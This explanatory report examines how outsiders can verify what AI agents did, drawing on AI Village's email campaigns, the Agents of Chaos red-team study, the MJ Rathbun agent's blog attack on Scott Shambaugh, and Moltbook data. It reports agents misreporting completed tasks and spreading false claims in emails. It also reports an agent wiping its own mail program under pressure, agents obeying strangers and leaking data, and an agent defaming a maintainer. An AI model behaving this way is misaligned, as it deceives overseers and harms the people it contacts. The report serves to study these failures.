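Several groups have tried to show that nobody except the agent could have used its key. An early attempt was TEE_HEE, an agent on X built by members of the AI company Nous Research and of Teleport and Flashbots, two crypto projects. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates its launch to 29 October 2024. It ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that prevents even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes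 the handover:

1. The developers gave the program the passwords to an email account and an X account.
2. The program replaced both passwords with new ones that only it knew, removed any linked phone number and apps from the X account, and logged out every other session.
3. It generated a private key for an Ethereum wallet inside the protected area and never sent the key out.
4. The hardware issued an attestation, a signed statement containing the X username and a fingerprint of the running software. Anyone could compute the fingerprint of the published code, compare the two, and check that the signature traced back to Intel, which made the processor.

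If the hardware is sound, a payment from that wallet must have come from that code. With Copperfinch, this would rule out Tomas making the swap on his phone, but the code might buy whatever he tells it to buy, so someone still has to read it.

TEE_HEE's developers also kept some control. They wrote the program, which posted every 30 minutes, and they could switch the machine off. The program would release the passwords to an administrator after seven days. The language model ran elsewhere, and the developers trusted an outside service, OpenRouter, to pass on its answers faithfully. *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, a pseudonymous critique that promotes a rival design, claims that people ended the experiment within a day.

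*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes building the check into the wallet, which would refuse any payment without a valid attestation. The ledger would then contain evidence about the software as well as the key, but that evidence would be limited to the software the attestation covers. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the attestation shows that a known safety filter handled the agent's answer, but the agent stays private, so users can't inspect what produced the text.

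Another approach is to prove what the model answered. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It could show that a particular language model produced "buy 40,000 KELP" from a particular input, even a secret one. Xia and colleagues consider models of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to be beyond current proof systems, and the leading models are probably much larger.

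Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend a less demanding method for agents that use a model over the internet. In a web proof, a third party helps certify the encrypted exchange between the agent's software and the model company's server. This shows that the server returned a given answer, though the company must still be trusted about which model it ran. In their tests, requests with web proofs typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. They also built a trading agent that supplies a proof for each decision.

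An operator could still cheat by running a model repeatedly. Suppose the model recommends buying KELP in one run out of ten. If Tomas runs it 20 times, the chance of at least one buy recommendation is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. He can then publish that answer with a valid proof and discard the rest, much as Ayrey chose among Truth Terminal's branches. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can suppress or delay outputs, and they describe full independence from the operator as future work.

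Proofs of this kind are least useful for establishing who set an agent's goal. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's model, tools and system prompt against approved versions before each run. Its developers have so far tested it only in simulation and without signed reports. Such a check could show that nobody had changed the instruction "maximise profit" since its approval, but not who wrote it or why. Outsiders could at least read the goal if the operator also published the prompt.

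Even then, the operator could steer the agent through what it reads. If Copperfinch takes ideas from posts on X, Tomas can praise KELP there from an anonymous account. The proof would correctly show that the agent read the post and decided to buy, but it would not reveal Tomas's part. All of these methods also need the operator's cooperation. An honest operator could use them to help convince buyers that an agent does its own trading, but someone running a covert agent would not provide the proof. As long as so few agents offer one, its absence gives little reason for suspicion.

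## Logged experiments with agents that could send email

When an operator publishes a record of an agent's work, outsiders can compare what the agent did with what the people it contacted saw. Sage, an American non-profit, has published such a record for AI Village, a project it has run since April 2025. The public can watch a group of agents pursue goals on their own computers. In December 2025, the agents sent thank-you emails to strangers from their Gmail accounts, and some of the recipients complained.

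### AI Village

The project started with four agents and had ten by that December, running on models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each agent has a Linux computer, a Google account and a place in a group chat. At each step, Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, the model receives its memory notes, the latest events and a new screenshot, and it responds with an action such as a click, typing or a chat message. After about 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write notes on what to remember, and the agent starts afresh with those notes.

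Sage usually sets a new goal each week. Viewers could message the agents at first, but Sage closed the chat to viewers during 2025. Sage's staff now typically send an opening message and one to four corrections a week.

Anyone can replay a day on the project's website. Researchers can also apply for the *AI Village dataset*, which Sage publishes under the name of its AI Digest site. It holds about 1.14 million steps of computer use, most of the screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory notes. A draft that an agent typed but never sent is also in the dataset, whereas Truth Terminal's discarded drafts left no public trace. Sage leaves out the exact prompts sent to the models and keeps the Village's software private, so readers still depend on Sage for some information.

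The dataset's documentation warns that "Agents misreport" and advises researchers to treat an agent's narration as a claim to check against the screenshots. It also warns about the daily summaries, because the models that wrote them never saw inside the computer sessions.

### The week of kindness

On 22 December 2025 Binksmith asked the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. He wanted them to help a variety of people, and an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

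Several agents chose to send thank-you emails. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The next day Haiku sent 31, Opus 12 and Claude Sonnet 14. On Christmas Eve Haiku wrote to Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system. The tally reached 118 acts of kindness that day and 157 by the end of Christmas Day.

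The agents verified these acts with a procedure they called "Law M". After pressing Send, an agent looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the email in its Sent folder. This proved that the email had gone out, but Binksmith had asked for proof that someone was glad to get it. The summary mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business, so the score under his rule was probably much closer to 1 than to 157.

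The tally of 157 acts may be unreliable because it comes from a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The summary's opening line gives "hundreds" of emails, and later emails are unlikely to explain the difference, because Binksmith banned unsolicited email at the start of the next day's run. Some of the 157 acts may not have been emails to strangers. One agent announced that all nine of its teammates had been "appreciated", and it is unclear whether the tally included thanks within the group.

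The summary also misdates the agents' discovery of two complaints, which it places at 18:10 UTC on 25 December. The programmer Dan Abramov asked them to tell the whole village that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop." But according to Opus's log, it emailed van Rossum at 10:28 a.m. California time on 25 December (18:28 UTC), 18 minutes after the agents had supposedly found his complaint. One agent also remarked that the complaints vindicated "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced at 18:00 on 26 December. The agents therefore probably found the complaints at 18:10 on the 26th, ten minutes into that day's run.

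The policy forbade emailing anyone who had not contacted the agents first. Some agents began preparing code contributions to other people's software projects instead. Binksmith ruled those out too, 37 minutes after the first ban.

### From one email to the full sequence

The email that made the episode famous went to Rob Pike, a co-designer of the Go programming language, who posted a screenshot of it on Bluesky with a furious reply. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", the address ended in agentvillage.org, and the signature listed the project's web page. The email ended with a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system and that its conversations were public by default.

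This agent was declared and its operator was traceable, but some readers still blamed the wrong organisation. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, saw people condemn Anthropic, which made the model but had nothing to do with the experiment. Naming the model in the sender line probably encouraged the mistake.

Willison then reconstructed how the email came about:

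1. He followed the project's name to its website and opened the replay page, but could not easily find Pike there.
2. His browser's developer tools, which list everything a page downloads, showed that the page was fetching what looked like full transcripts.
3. He used a program of his own to load the page in an automated browser, wait ten seconds and save every file it received.
4. He had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write a script to unpack the files, and a search for Pike's name found matches.
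5. He asked Claude Code to pull out every relevant entry and put them in order.

At 18:37 UTC Opus reported that it had found Pike's address and typed it into an email, but that its computer session had ended before it could write anything else. It had found the address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of Pike's code changes on GitHub, which reveals an author's email address even when the profile hides it. It had added the subject line by 18:39 and the body by 18:42. At 18:43 it declared the act complete because the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

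These entries are the agent's own reports, selected by another AI system, and the dataset's guidance is to treat them as claims to check. Pike's screenshot supports the main points. It shows the same subject line and the same minute. The hour differs, but the 5:43 AM on Pike's copy would be 18:43 UTC if his clock was 11 hours ahead, as Sydney's is in December. Tom Hawking wrote in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Pike woke to the email on Christmas Day. If the time-zone explanation is right, it was already 26 December where Pike was.

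| | In Pike's inbox | In the published logs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Gratitude "on this Christmas Day" | A goal from Sage to do as many kind acts as possible |
| Source of the address | No indication | A GitHub code change |
| Other recipients | No indication | Van Rossum and Anders Hejlsberg, a Microsoft programmer, in the preceding half-hour |
| Method | A finished email | Typing and clicking in Gmail over several sessions |
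| Measure of success | "Appreciation" | One more item in the Sent folder |

Without the signature and the notice, Pike would have had little evidence that an agent sent the email. The text was fluent and specific to his career, but a person with a chatbot or a script could also have produced it. The timing wouldn't have identified the sender either. Opus sent its three emails that morning at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43, which is slow for a mailing script and quite possible for a person. The whole Village also ran for only a few hours each weekday, during California office hours.

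The logs also show who decided what. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review published by the project, Shoshannah Tekofsky writes that the spam incident happened "without human prompting". That seems right for the choice of email, the recipients, the wording and the decision to send, but Sage set the goal and emphasized quantity.

### Claims the recipients could not check

Binksmith replied to Willison that Sage should probably have changed the agents' instructions earlier, in the autumn of 2025, when they started emailing organisations while working on a goal to reduce global poverty. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* compares those emails, and a second batch promoting a puzzle game, with the logs. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen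 emails reached anyone, and an outsider who collected all of those would still have missed most of the campaign.

The emails also contained false statements. The agents had built a web tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down in two replies. Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails until Opus 4.1 was telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus's memory file held both its own correct note of the rejection and Sonnet's claim, and Sage found nothing in Opus's reasoning about wanting to deceive anyone. A charity that received one of these emails could have checked the claim with Heifer, but couldn't have told from the email alone whether the sender was lying, confused or repeating another agent's claim.

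In November Sage had found no case of an agent stating an intention to lie and then doing so. Tekofsky later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting actions it had never taken. That rate, about one in 1,700 summaries, is a poor estimate of how often the agents made false claims, because many false claims came with no such statement.

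### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) at the Bau Lab and elsewhere set out to provoke failures of this kind. They ran six OpenClaw agents on rented servers in February 2026, four using Kimi K2.5, a freely downloadable model, and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and largely free use of their machines, and they talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to trick or break them.

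In the first of the study's eleven cases, the one most relevant to public traces, a researcher called Natalie gave an agent named Ash a made-up password to keep secret, and later pressed it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered what it called a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and then wiped the email program on its own machine. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

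The next day the owner asked Ash to sum up the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work". Another agent then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting Natalie's password without authorisation. A reader of Moltbook would have found two sources saying the password had been deleted, when it had not been. Ash's post might also have looked spontaneous, although the owner had asked for it.

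In the second case, agents obeyed people who did not own them, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. In the third, an agent refused to give out a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. In the fourth, researchers set two agents to answer each other, and the agents continued for about an hour. One of them had earlier started two background programs with no stopping point and reported "Setup Complete". The other seven cases cover denial of service, the influence of the model company's values, harm to an agent, impersonation of an owner, knowledge sharing among agents, corruption of an agent, and libel among agents.

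Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task as done when the state of the machine contradicted it. These agents' accounts of their own actions can therefore be badly wrong, even when the agent has no apparent reason to mislead. The researchers did not estimate how often this happens, and the rate in ordinary use can't be inferred from their cases, because they were looking for examples and had ignored OpenClaw's advice against exposing an agent to people its owner doesn't trust.

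People also misjudged the agents. The experiment on endless conversation began with an accident, when two agents seemed stuck replying to each other and their owner panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. Someone reading only the messages could easily make the same mistake, since even an owner with full access took a human-driven exchange for a runaway one.

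The agents acted less independently than their tools allowed. People started most of their actions, and the agents rarely used the heartbeat or scheduled jobs to pursue anything by themselves, even when told to act autonomously. This was partly due to software faults, since scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, but the agents seldom set up such jobs unprompted after the upgrade either. An agent instructed to check email and reply when appropriate answered the same messages again and again, because nobody had told it when to stop. Those repeated replies gave recipients a better clue that software was at work than anything in Pike's email apart from its labels.

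### What the Village has left in public since

AI Village has grown. Binksmith counted more than 15 agents in June 2026, and Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports 27, running eight hours a day. Their instructions now require them to request approval before they contact a person or post on a site meant for people. They submit the recipient and the text, and a human at Sage approves the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. The email itself would look the same as before, so a recipient would have to read the project's FAQ to learn that someone had vetted it.

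The agents need no approval to reply to people who write first or to message AI systems outside the Village, and much of their public activity has moved to these channels. In a 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, they built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but aimed most of their publicity at other AIs. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that they collected $510, compared with roughly $2,000 the year before, when viewers could still join the chat. An account named Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) posted progress reports on the Effective Altruism Forum, with links to a public tracker. Later posts listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* include a first-person story about borrowing play money from a stranger, betting it all on tennis and refusing to pay it back.

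The largest trace is on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents. At the time of Tekofsky's article, it had 37 writers, and the Village's Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments.

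## How an agent with a hidden operator was reconstructed from its activity

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh by name on its blog. The account presented itself as an AI agent, but nobody knew who ran it, and it had no public log like AI Village's. Shambaugh and his readers examined the traces it had left on GitHub. They made a strong case that software was operating the account, but a much weaker one about who had chosen the attack.

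### The attack

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title, Shambaugh (2026) explains that poor AI-written code had been straining the maintainers, so they had begun to require that a person who understood each change take part in submitting it.

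MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, which Longterm Wiki dates to 31 January. Ten days later it submitted a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept or decline. The change was a small speed improvement that Shambaugh had worked out himself and left as a learning task for beginners. He closed the pull request because the account's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent.

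The account replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post attributed the refusal to insecurity and prejudice, used Shambaugh's own contributions to portray him as a hypocrite, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". An apology followed, but the first post stayed online. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog.

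### What the activity showed

Timestamps were the best evidence. Shambaugh had publicly asked for statistics on when the account was active, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to compile them. With a fuller set of data, Shambaugh found that the account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening until Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into that period.

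The account worked at regular intervals for 59 hours with no break long enough for sleep, which nearly rules out one person doing everything by hand. A team working in shifts could have done it, though that would be a lot of effort for minor code fixes. A scripted bot could also run for 59 hours, but this account wrote code, answered comments, researched a stranger and published posts about him, and a programmer could hardly have planned those steps in advance.

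The run is weaker evidence that the agent acted without instructions in the attack itself. The attack came eight hours into the run, and an operator who started the agent on Tuesday evening could still have been awake to send it a message. The activity in the other 51 hours shows only that the account could carry on without a person at the keyboard.

Shambaugh also sorted the activity by time of day, because a person's account goes quiet at night and an agent's need not, but this test failed. Much of the activity consisted of replies, and he concluded that the chart probably reflected the habits of American users. Suppose an agent checks for comments every half hour and answers each one. If it receives 20 comments between 2 and 3 p.m. New York time and one between 3 and 4 a.m., its replies will follow about the same pattern, and it will look like a person who sleeps at night in New York.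 Counting only actions that weren't replies, such as opening new pull requests, would avoid much of this problem, although three days give few examples. The 59-hour run is less affected because it depends on the lack of a long gap, not on how busy each hour was. Shambaugh put the data online for others to analyze.

The other clues came mostly from the text. Shambaugh argues that the account researched him and published two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, faster than a person could have done by hand. Typing 1,100 words at 40 words a minute takes nearly half an hour, before any research. But a person could have generated the same text with a chatbot in a minute or two and uploaded it. The speed suggests that a language model wrote the posts, but it doesn't show who was using the model.

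The invented facts have the same limit, because made-up details can reach the public without any agent. Within days, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article on the attack containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site admitted that they came from an AI tool its human reporter had used.

Shambaugh also lists habits common in AI writing, including em-dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions, headings, lists and a constantly serious tone, but text that someone pastes from a chatbot has these too. One of his readers instead thought the attack differed so much in style from the agent's earlier posts that a person was probably role-playing through the agent. A change of model could also explain the different tone, and the operator later said that the agent switched between several models.

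Willison (2026), in a short post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noticed a quicker clue in the profile, a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji that fit the crustacean theme of OpenClaw and its earlier names. A reader of Shambaugh's traced the profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. The reader thought the use of a real person's photograph hinted that a human was impersonating a bot. Another reader replied that an OpenClaw bot without a crab or lobster in its name would be stranger. Anyone can pick such a name and emoji, so they were a good reason to look further but proved little.

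Researchers who study pull requests in bulk rely on marks of this kind. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) separates agents' work from people's by looking for signs of an agent in places such as the title and description, and notes that its "human" group is strictly the group with no such signs. Pull requests made with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come from the developer's own account, so if the developer removed the marks, the agent's work could be counted as human. MJ Rathbun was easy to spot because its operator had not tried to disguise it.

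### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the agent's operator posted an anonymous statement on its blog. Shambaugh had asked anyone making that claim to send him a key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. The statement was similar evidence, because it showed that the poster controlled the blog. Shambaugh found a few clues to the person's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

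The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the operator's personal files, and had its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies so that none of them would see everything it did. The operator also had it schedule tasks to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects, write fixes, submit them and answer comments. The agent kept the blog too, which let the operator follow its work without getting messages.

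After that, by this account, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

If this is true, the operator set the goal, left the content to the agent, and had it arrange the timing through its scheduled tasks. The operator never approved the attack but had already told the agent to reply to people without asking first. So the agent could decide to publish the post only because the operator had handed over all such decisions in advance.

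The operator's statement has some weak points. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, but between those denials the operator writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, since the clause makes little sense otherwise, but as written it is an admission. The operator also says they answered the agent's reports of negative feedback only with "you should act more professional". In an earlier GitHub comment, the agent had mentioned different guidance, to "work out issues with maintainers" and to "not waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the units of text that model companies charge for). The operator may have said this on another occasion, or the agent may have made it up. In the same comment the agent named itself as its own deployer, and Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to be strong evidence.

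Shambaugh noticed that the operator's post has curly apostrophes, which word processors insert, while the agent's posts have straight ones. He infers that the operator wrote the post in a word processor and pasted it in. It also has spelling mistakes and is less focused than the agent's posts. These differences are decent evidence that the operator's post and the attack reached the blog by different routes, but poor evidence that two people wrote them, because one person can use both a chatbot and a word processor, and find-and-replace can change every apostrophe.

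### The personality file

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which Shambaugh prints in full. Some of its lines seem to encourage conflict. They describe the agent as "a scientific programming God" and tell it to "Call things out", to "Champion Free Speech" and not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Other lines call for restraint. They include an "Only Real Rule" that begins "Don't be an asshole", a call for "Charm over cruelty", and an instruction to be brief, though the agent's complaint ran to 1,100 words. The file makes the attack easier to understand, but few people reading it beforehand would have predicted one. Shambaugh stresses that the file is ordinary and contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

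It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. The mistake in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests that a person wrote that one. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, and the agent could have added them itself. In the copy that Shambaugh printed, the passage beginning "Don't stand down" has curly apostrophes, like the operator's statement, while the rest of the file has straight ones. Someone, perhaps the operator, may have pasted the passage in. This is weak evidence, since models sometimes produce curly apostrophes and copying can alter them. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* prints the same passage with straight ones.

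The agent had posted its own version of the file on a blog, and it matched the operator's version except that the last several lines were missing. The match adds little evidence, because the operator could also post to that blog.

### Shambaugh's three hypotheses

In his fourth post, Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave his personal odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence he gives for it |
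|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | The 59-hour run, the speed and the invented facts; an AI style quite unlike the operator's; the operator's denial; an apology and no further attacks, which don't suit a troll |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could message the agent throughout; the statement and SOUL.md may be inventions; the excitement about OpenClaw gave a motive to fake independence |
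| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; a timing study of Moltbook that put many of its posts down to people posing as bots |

He divides the first explanation into two versions, one in which the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md and one in which the agent's own edits gradually made it combative. He thinks a mixture is most likely, in which the operator supplied several lines, the agent added others, and the operator monitored the result only loosely.

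The operator may also have had a financial motive. Someone launched a RATHBUN token an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, a forum used by many programmers. Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected to the operator launched it, much as a stranger apparently created GOAT.

The odds are one person's judgement, and most of the forensic evidence has no bearing on the choice between the first two explanations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes this plain:

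odds after = odds before × P(evidence if undirected) / P(evidence if directed)

An agent ordered to attack Shambaugh would also have run for 59 hours, written just as fast and used just as many dashes. The fraction for those items is about 1, so they don't change the odds. The operator's denial changes them only slightly. Suppose 95% of operators who had nothing to do with the attack would deny ordering it, and 80% of those who had ordered it would also deny it. The fraction is then about 1.2, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into roughly 3.6 to 1. Shambaugh's own figures give odds of 3.75 to 1. He must have based much of that on his view that people usually start these agents and come back a week later to see what they have done.

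The apology and the absence of further attacks help to distinguish the two, since a troll would probably have kept going. But one of Shambaugh's readers reported many attempts by strangers to steer the agent with instructions sent through its GitHub pages, so the apology may not have originated with the agent either.

The lack of an earlier attack only weakly supports the third explanation. If thousands of agents are submitting code and only one refusal in ten thousand provokes a reprisal, there will still be a first victim, and that case will be widely reported.

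On this evidence, a language model almost certainly wrote the attack, and an agent was very likely operating the account. The first two explanations agree on both points. It is only a reasonable guess that the agent chose the attack. Other accounts of the case sometimes express doubt about the wrong claims. In the heading on its copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the AI Incident Database says that the agent "allegedly" published the post, although the evidence for that is strong. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, published some months later, states as fact that the agent wrote it "as retribution".

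Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the public whether an operator ordered the attack or the agent produced it unasked, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. He has a point about the victims, but the right response depends on the answer. If operators order such attacks, the remedy is to find and punish them, but if agents produce them unasked, even a well-meaning operator needs to limit what an agent can publish. One of his readers added that leaving the question vague lets people pass off deliberate harm as a software error.

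### What the missing prompts could settle

Daniel Feenberg commented under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right about the attack. He also wrote that there was no evidence of the AI acting without supervision, which is too strong, because one operator could not have watched it for all 59 hours.

GitHub preserves code and comments but not the instructions that led to them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a review of documents about AI-written code, calls this problem "lost provenance". Software vendors raised it most often, including two that sell products for storing agents' sessions. Maintainers were more worried about accountability, which seven of their nine documents mention.

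The operator's computer would have held much more. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed an early-February version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared the disk before and after each of a series of actions. The richest records were the session transcripts, which contain every user message with its time, every tool call and its result, and whatever the model company disclosed of the model's reasoning. Separate files record each run of a scheduled task.

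With those files, an investigator could find the command that published the attack and work backwards to its trigger. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent initiated, and those nobody can classify. Even by the operator's own account, the attack might count as derived from an ambiguous instruction, because "respond how you want" is still an instruction to respond.

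The transcripts could also help show who made SOUL.md combative. They record changes the agent makes with its file tools, but not changes a person makes in a text editor. If the transcripts contained no edit adding "Don't stand down" to the file, the operator would be the likely author.

Full access would still leave gaps, because some model companies return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and that reasoning often omits what influenced the answer. Running the agent again would not recover what happened either. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md.

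The operator could also doctor the transcripts before releasing them. OpenClaw keeps a separate log, and a tool call that appears there but not in the transcript is a sign of tampering. However, OpenClaw routinely deletes logs more than 24 hours old, so those from the day of the attack were probably gone by the time the operator came forward.

Nobody appears to have published MJ Rathbun's transcripts, and by Shambaugh's fourth post the account had gone quiet. The model companies may have kept records of what the agent sent them, and the operator could not have altered those records. But because the operator kept switching models, each company would have only part of the conversation, and an investigator would first have to find out which companies to ask.

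## What data from Moltbook show about a population of agents

Researchers could download public records of more than 100,000 accounts in bulk from Moltbook, the network for AI agents. They could measure how these accounts behaved as a group much better than they could tell which ones were agents, because the site barely checked who or what was posting.

### How an account joined and posted

Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, modelled it on Reddit. Accounts post in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote, and the votes an account receives add up to its karma. People can read the site in a browser, but accounts act through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a website. Spinner and Illingworth, in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, describe how a bot of theirs registered:

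1. A program sent Moltbook a name and a description.
2. Moltbook returned an API key (a secret string that the program must include in later requests), a link for claiming the account and a verification code.
3. The owner opened the link and posted the code on X.
4. The account could then post and vote by sending requests with its key.

The post on X shows that someone with an X account claims the agent, but the procedure doesn't show that a language model chooses what to post. Moltbook accepted Spinner and Illingworth's own bot like any other member, although its code fixes each step it takes. The bot fetches posts, has Claude list their themes, publishes a summary and upvotes the posts it mentions.

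OpenClaw agents kept returning to Moltbook because the Moltbook skill had added the site's instruction file to their heartbeat checklist. The copy of the skill that Willison read set an interval of at least four hours between visits, while the copy quoted in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) set it at 30 minutes. On each visit, an agent checked the feed and might comment or post.

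*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a study of the site by the security company Zenity Labs, reports that an OpenClaw agent will publish a post with the exact wording its owner gives it. A person could also send the posting request by hand, without an agent. The documentation that Luo and colleagues relied on, which said that humans could not directly write posts, was therefore wrong in practice.

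In February Moltbook added a reverse captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model but to take a person too long to solve. It didn't keep people out. *When Agents Talk* (2026), from the security firm 10a Labs, points out that they can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model.

### From launch to Meta's ownership

Moltbook launched on 28 January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports 44 posts that day, about 400 the next and about 7,400 on 30 January. Schlicht said he had written none of the code and had let an AI build the site.

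*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a serious security fault in the site. Wiz's researchers found the address of Moltbook's database and a key to it in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Publishing such a key is normally safe because rules inside the database limit what its holder can see. Moltbook had not set those rules, so the key gave access to every table, including the one that held the API keys of about 1.5 million registered agents.

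Anyone with those keys could post as any agent, because Moltbook identified an account only by its key. The server published each post under the name of the account whose key came with the request, whichever computer sent it. A blockchain wallet's key works the same way, but Moltbook kept everyone's keys together where anyone could read them. Changing an existing post didn't require an agent's key. After Moltbook had blocked outsiders from reading the sensitive tables, they could still change posts, and Wiz edited a live one to prove it.

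Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole at 01:00 the next day. The site went offline for a time and replaced all the agents' keys. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the fault independently, so others may have found it too. Some posts from the first days may not have come from the accounts named on them, or may have been altered since. Holtz finished collecting data on the morning of 31 January, so the whole sample predates the repair.

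Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the site was still running in October, when the Brazilian magazine Exame analysed 24,538 of its posts. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that the ten busiest accounts wrote 6% of the posts in the viral phase and 52% in the sample from June to September. Recent posts therefore mostly show what ten accounts write, not what agents in general write. Between the two periods, the share of posts with terms related to consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, and the share about engineering agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

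### How many agents there were

The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone*, an article from launch week, shows corrections to its count of registered agents, from 35,000 to 150,000 and then to 1,146,946. Wiz found that about 17,000 humans owned the 1.5 million agents registered by the end of January, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

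The average of 88 agents per owner is misleading. Registering took one request, and nothing limited how many a program could send, so one person with a short script could have added hundreds of thousands of names. Claiming an account was a separate step, and an unclaimed account has no known owner. Luo and colleagues found that 20,894 agents had posted by 2 February, of whom 17,745 had a linked X account. That is close to the number of owners Wiz had seen two days earlier. The two groups may not be the same people, but most likely a typical owner had about one agent that posted, and most of the 1.5 million names were never used. It is hard to see how 17,000 owners could have left well over a million accounts idle by registering and never setting up their agent, which is how Luo and colleagues explain the silent accounts.

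About 1.6 million agents had registered by 2 February, but only 1.3% of them had ever posted. The total reached 2.6 million by 12 February (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*), then grew much more slowly, to 2.92 million on 1 October. On that date, Moltbook listed only 214,000 of these agents as verified and linked to a person.

Researchers who collected posts directly got a better idea of the active population, but their samples differ greatly in size. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (*Let There Be Claws*, 2026) gathered 20,040 posts up to 8 February, whereas the dataset Li and colleagues used already had 122,438 on 4 February. Price and colleagues must have missed at least five posts in six, and they acknowledge that their method could miss posts made at busy times or those that disappeared quickly.

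| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 6,159 |
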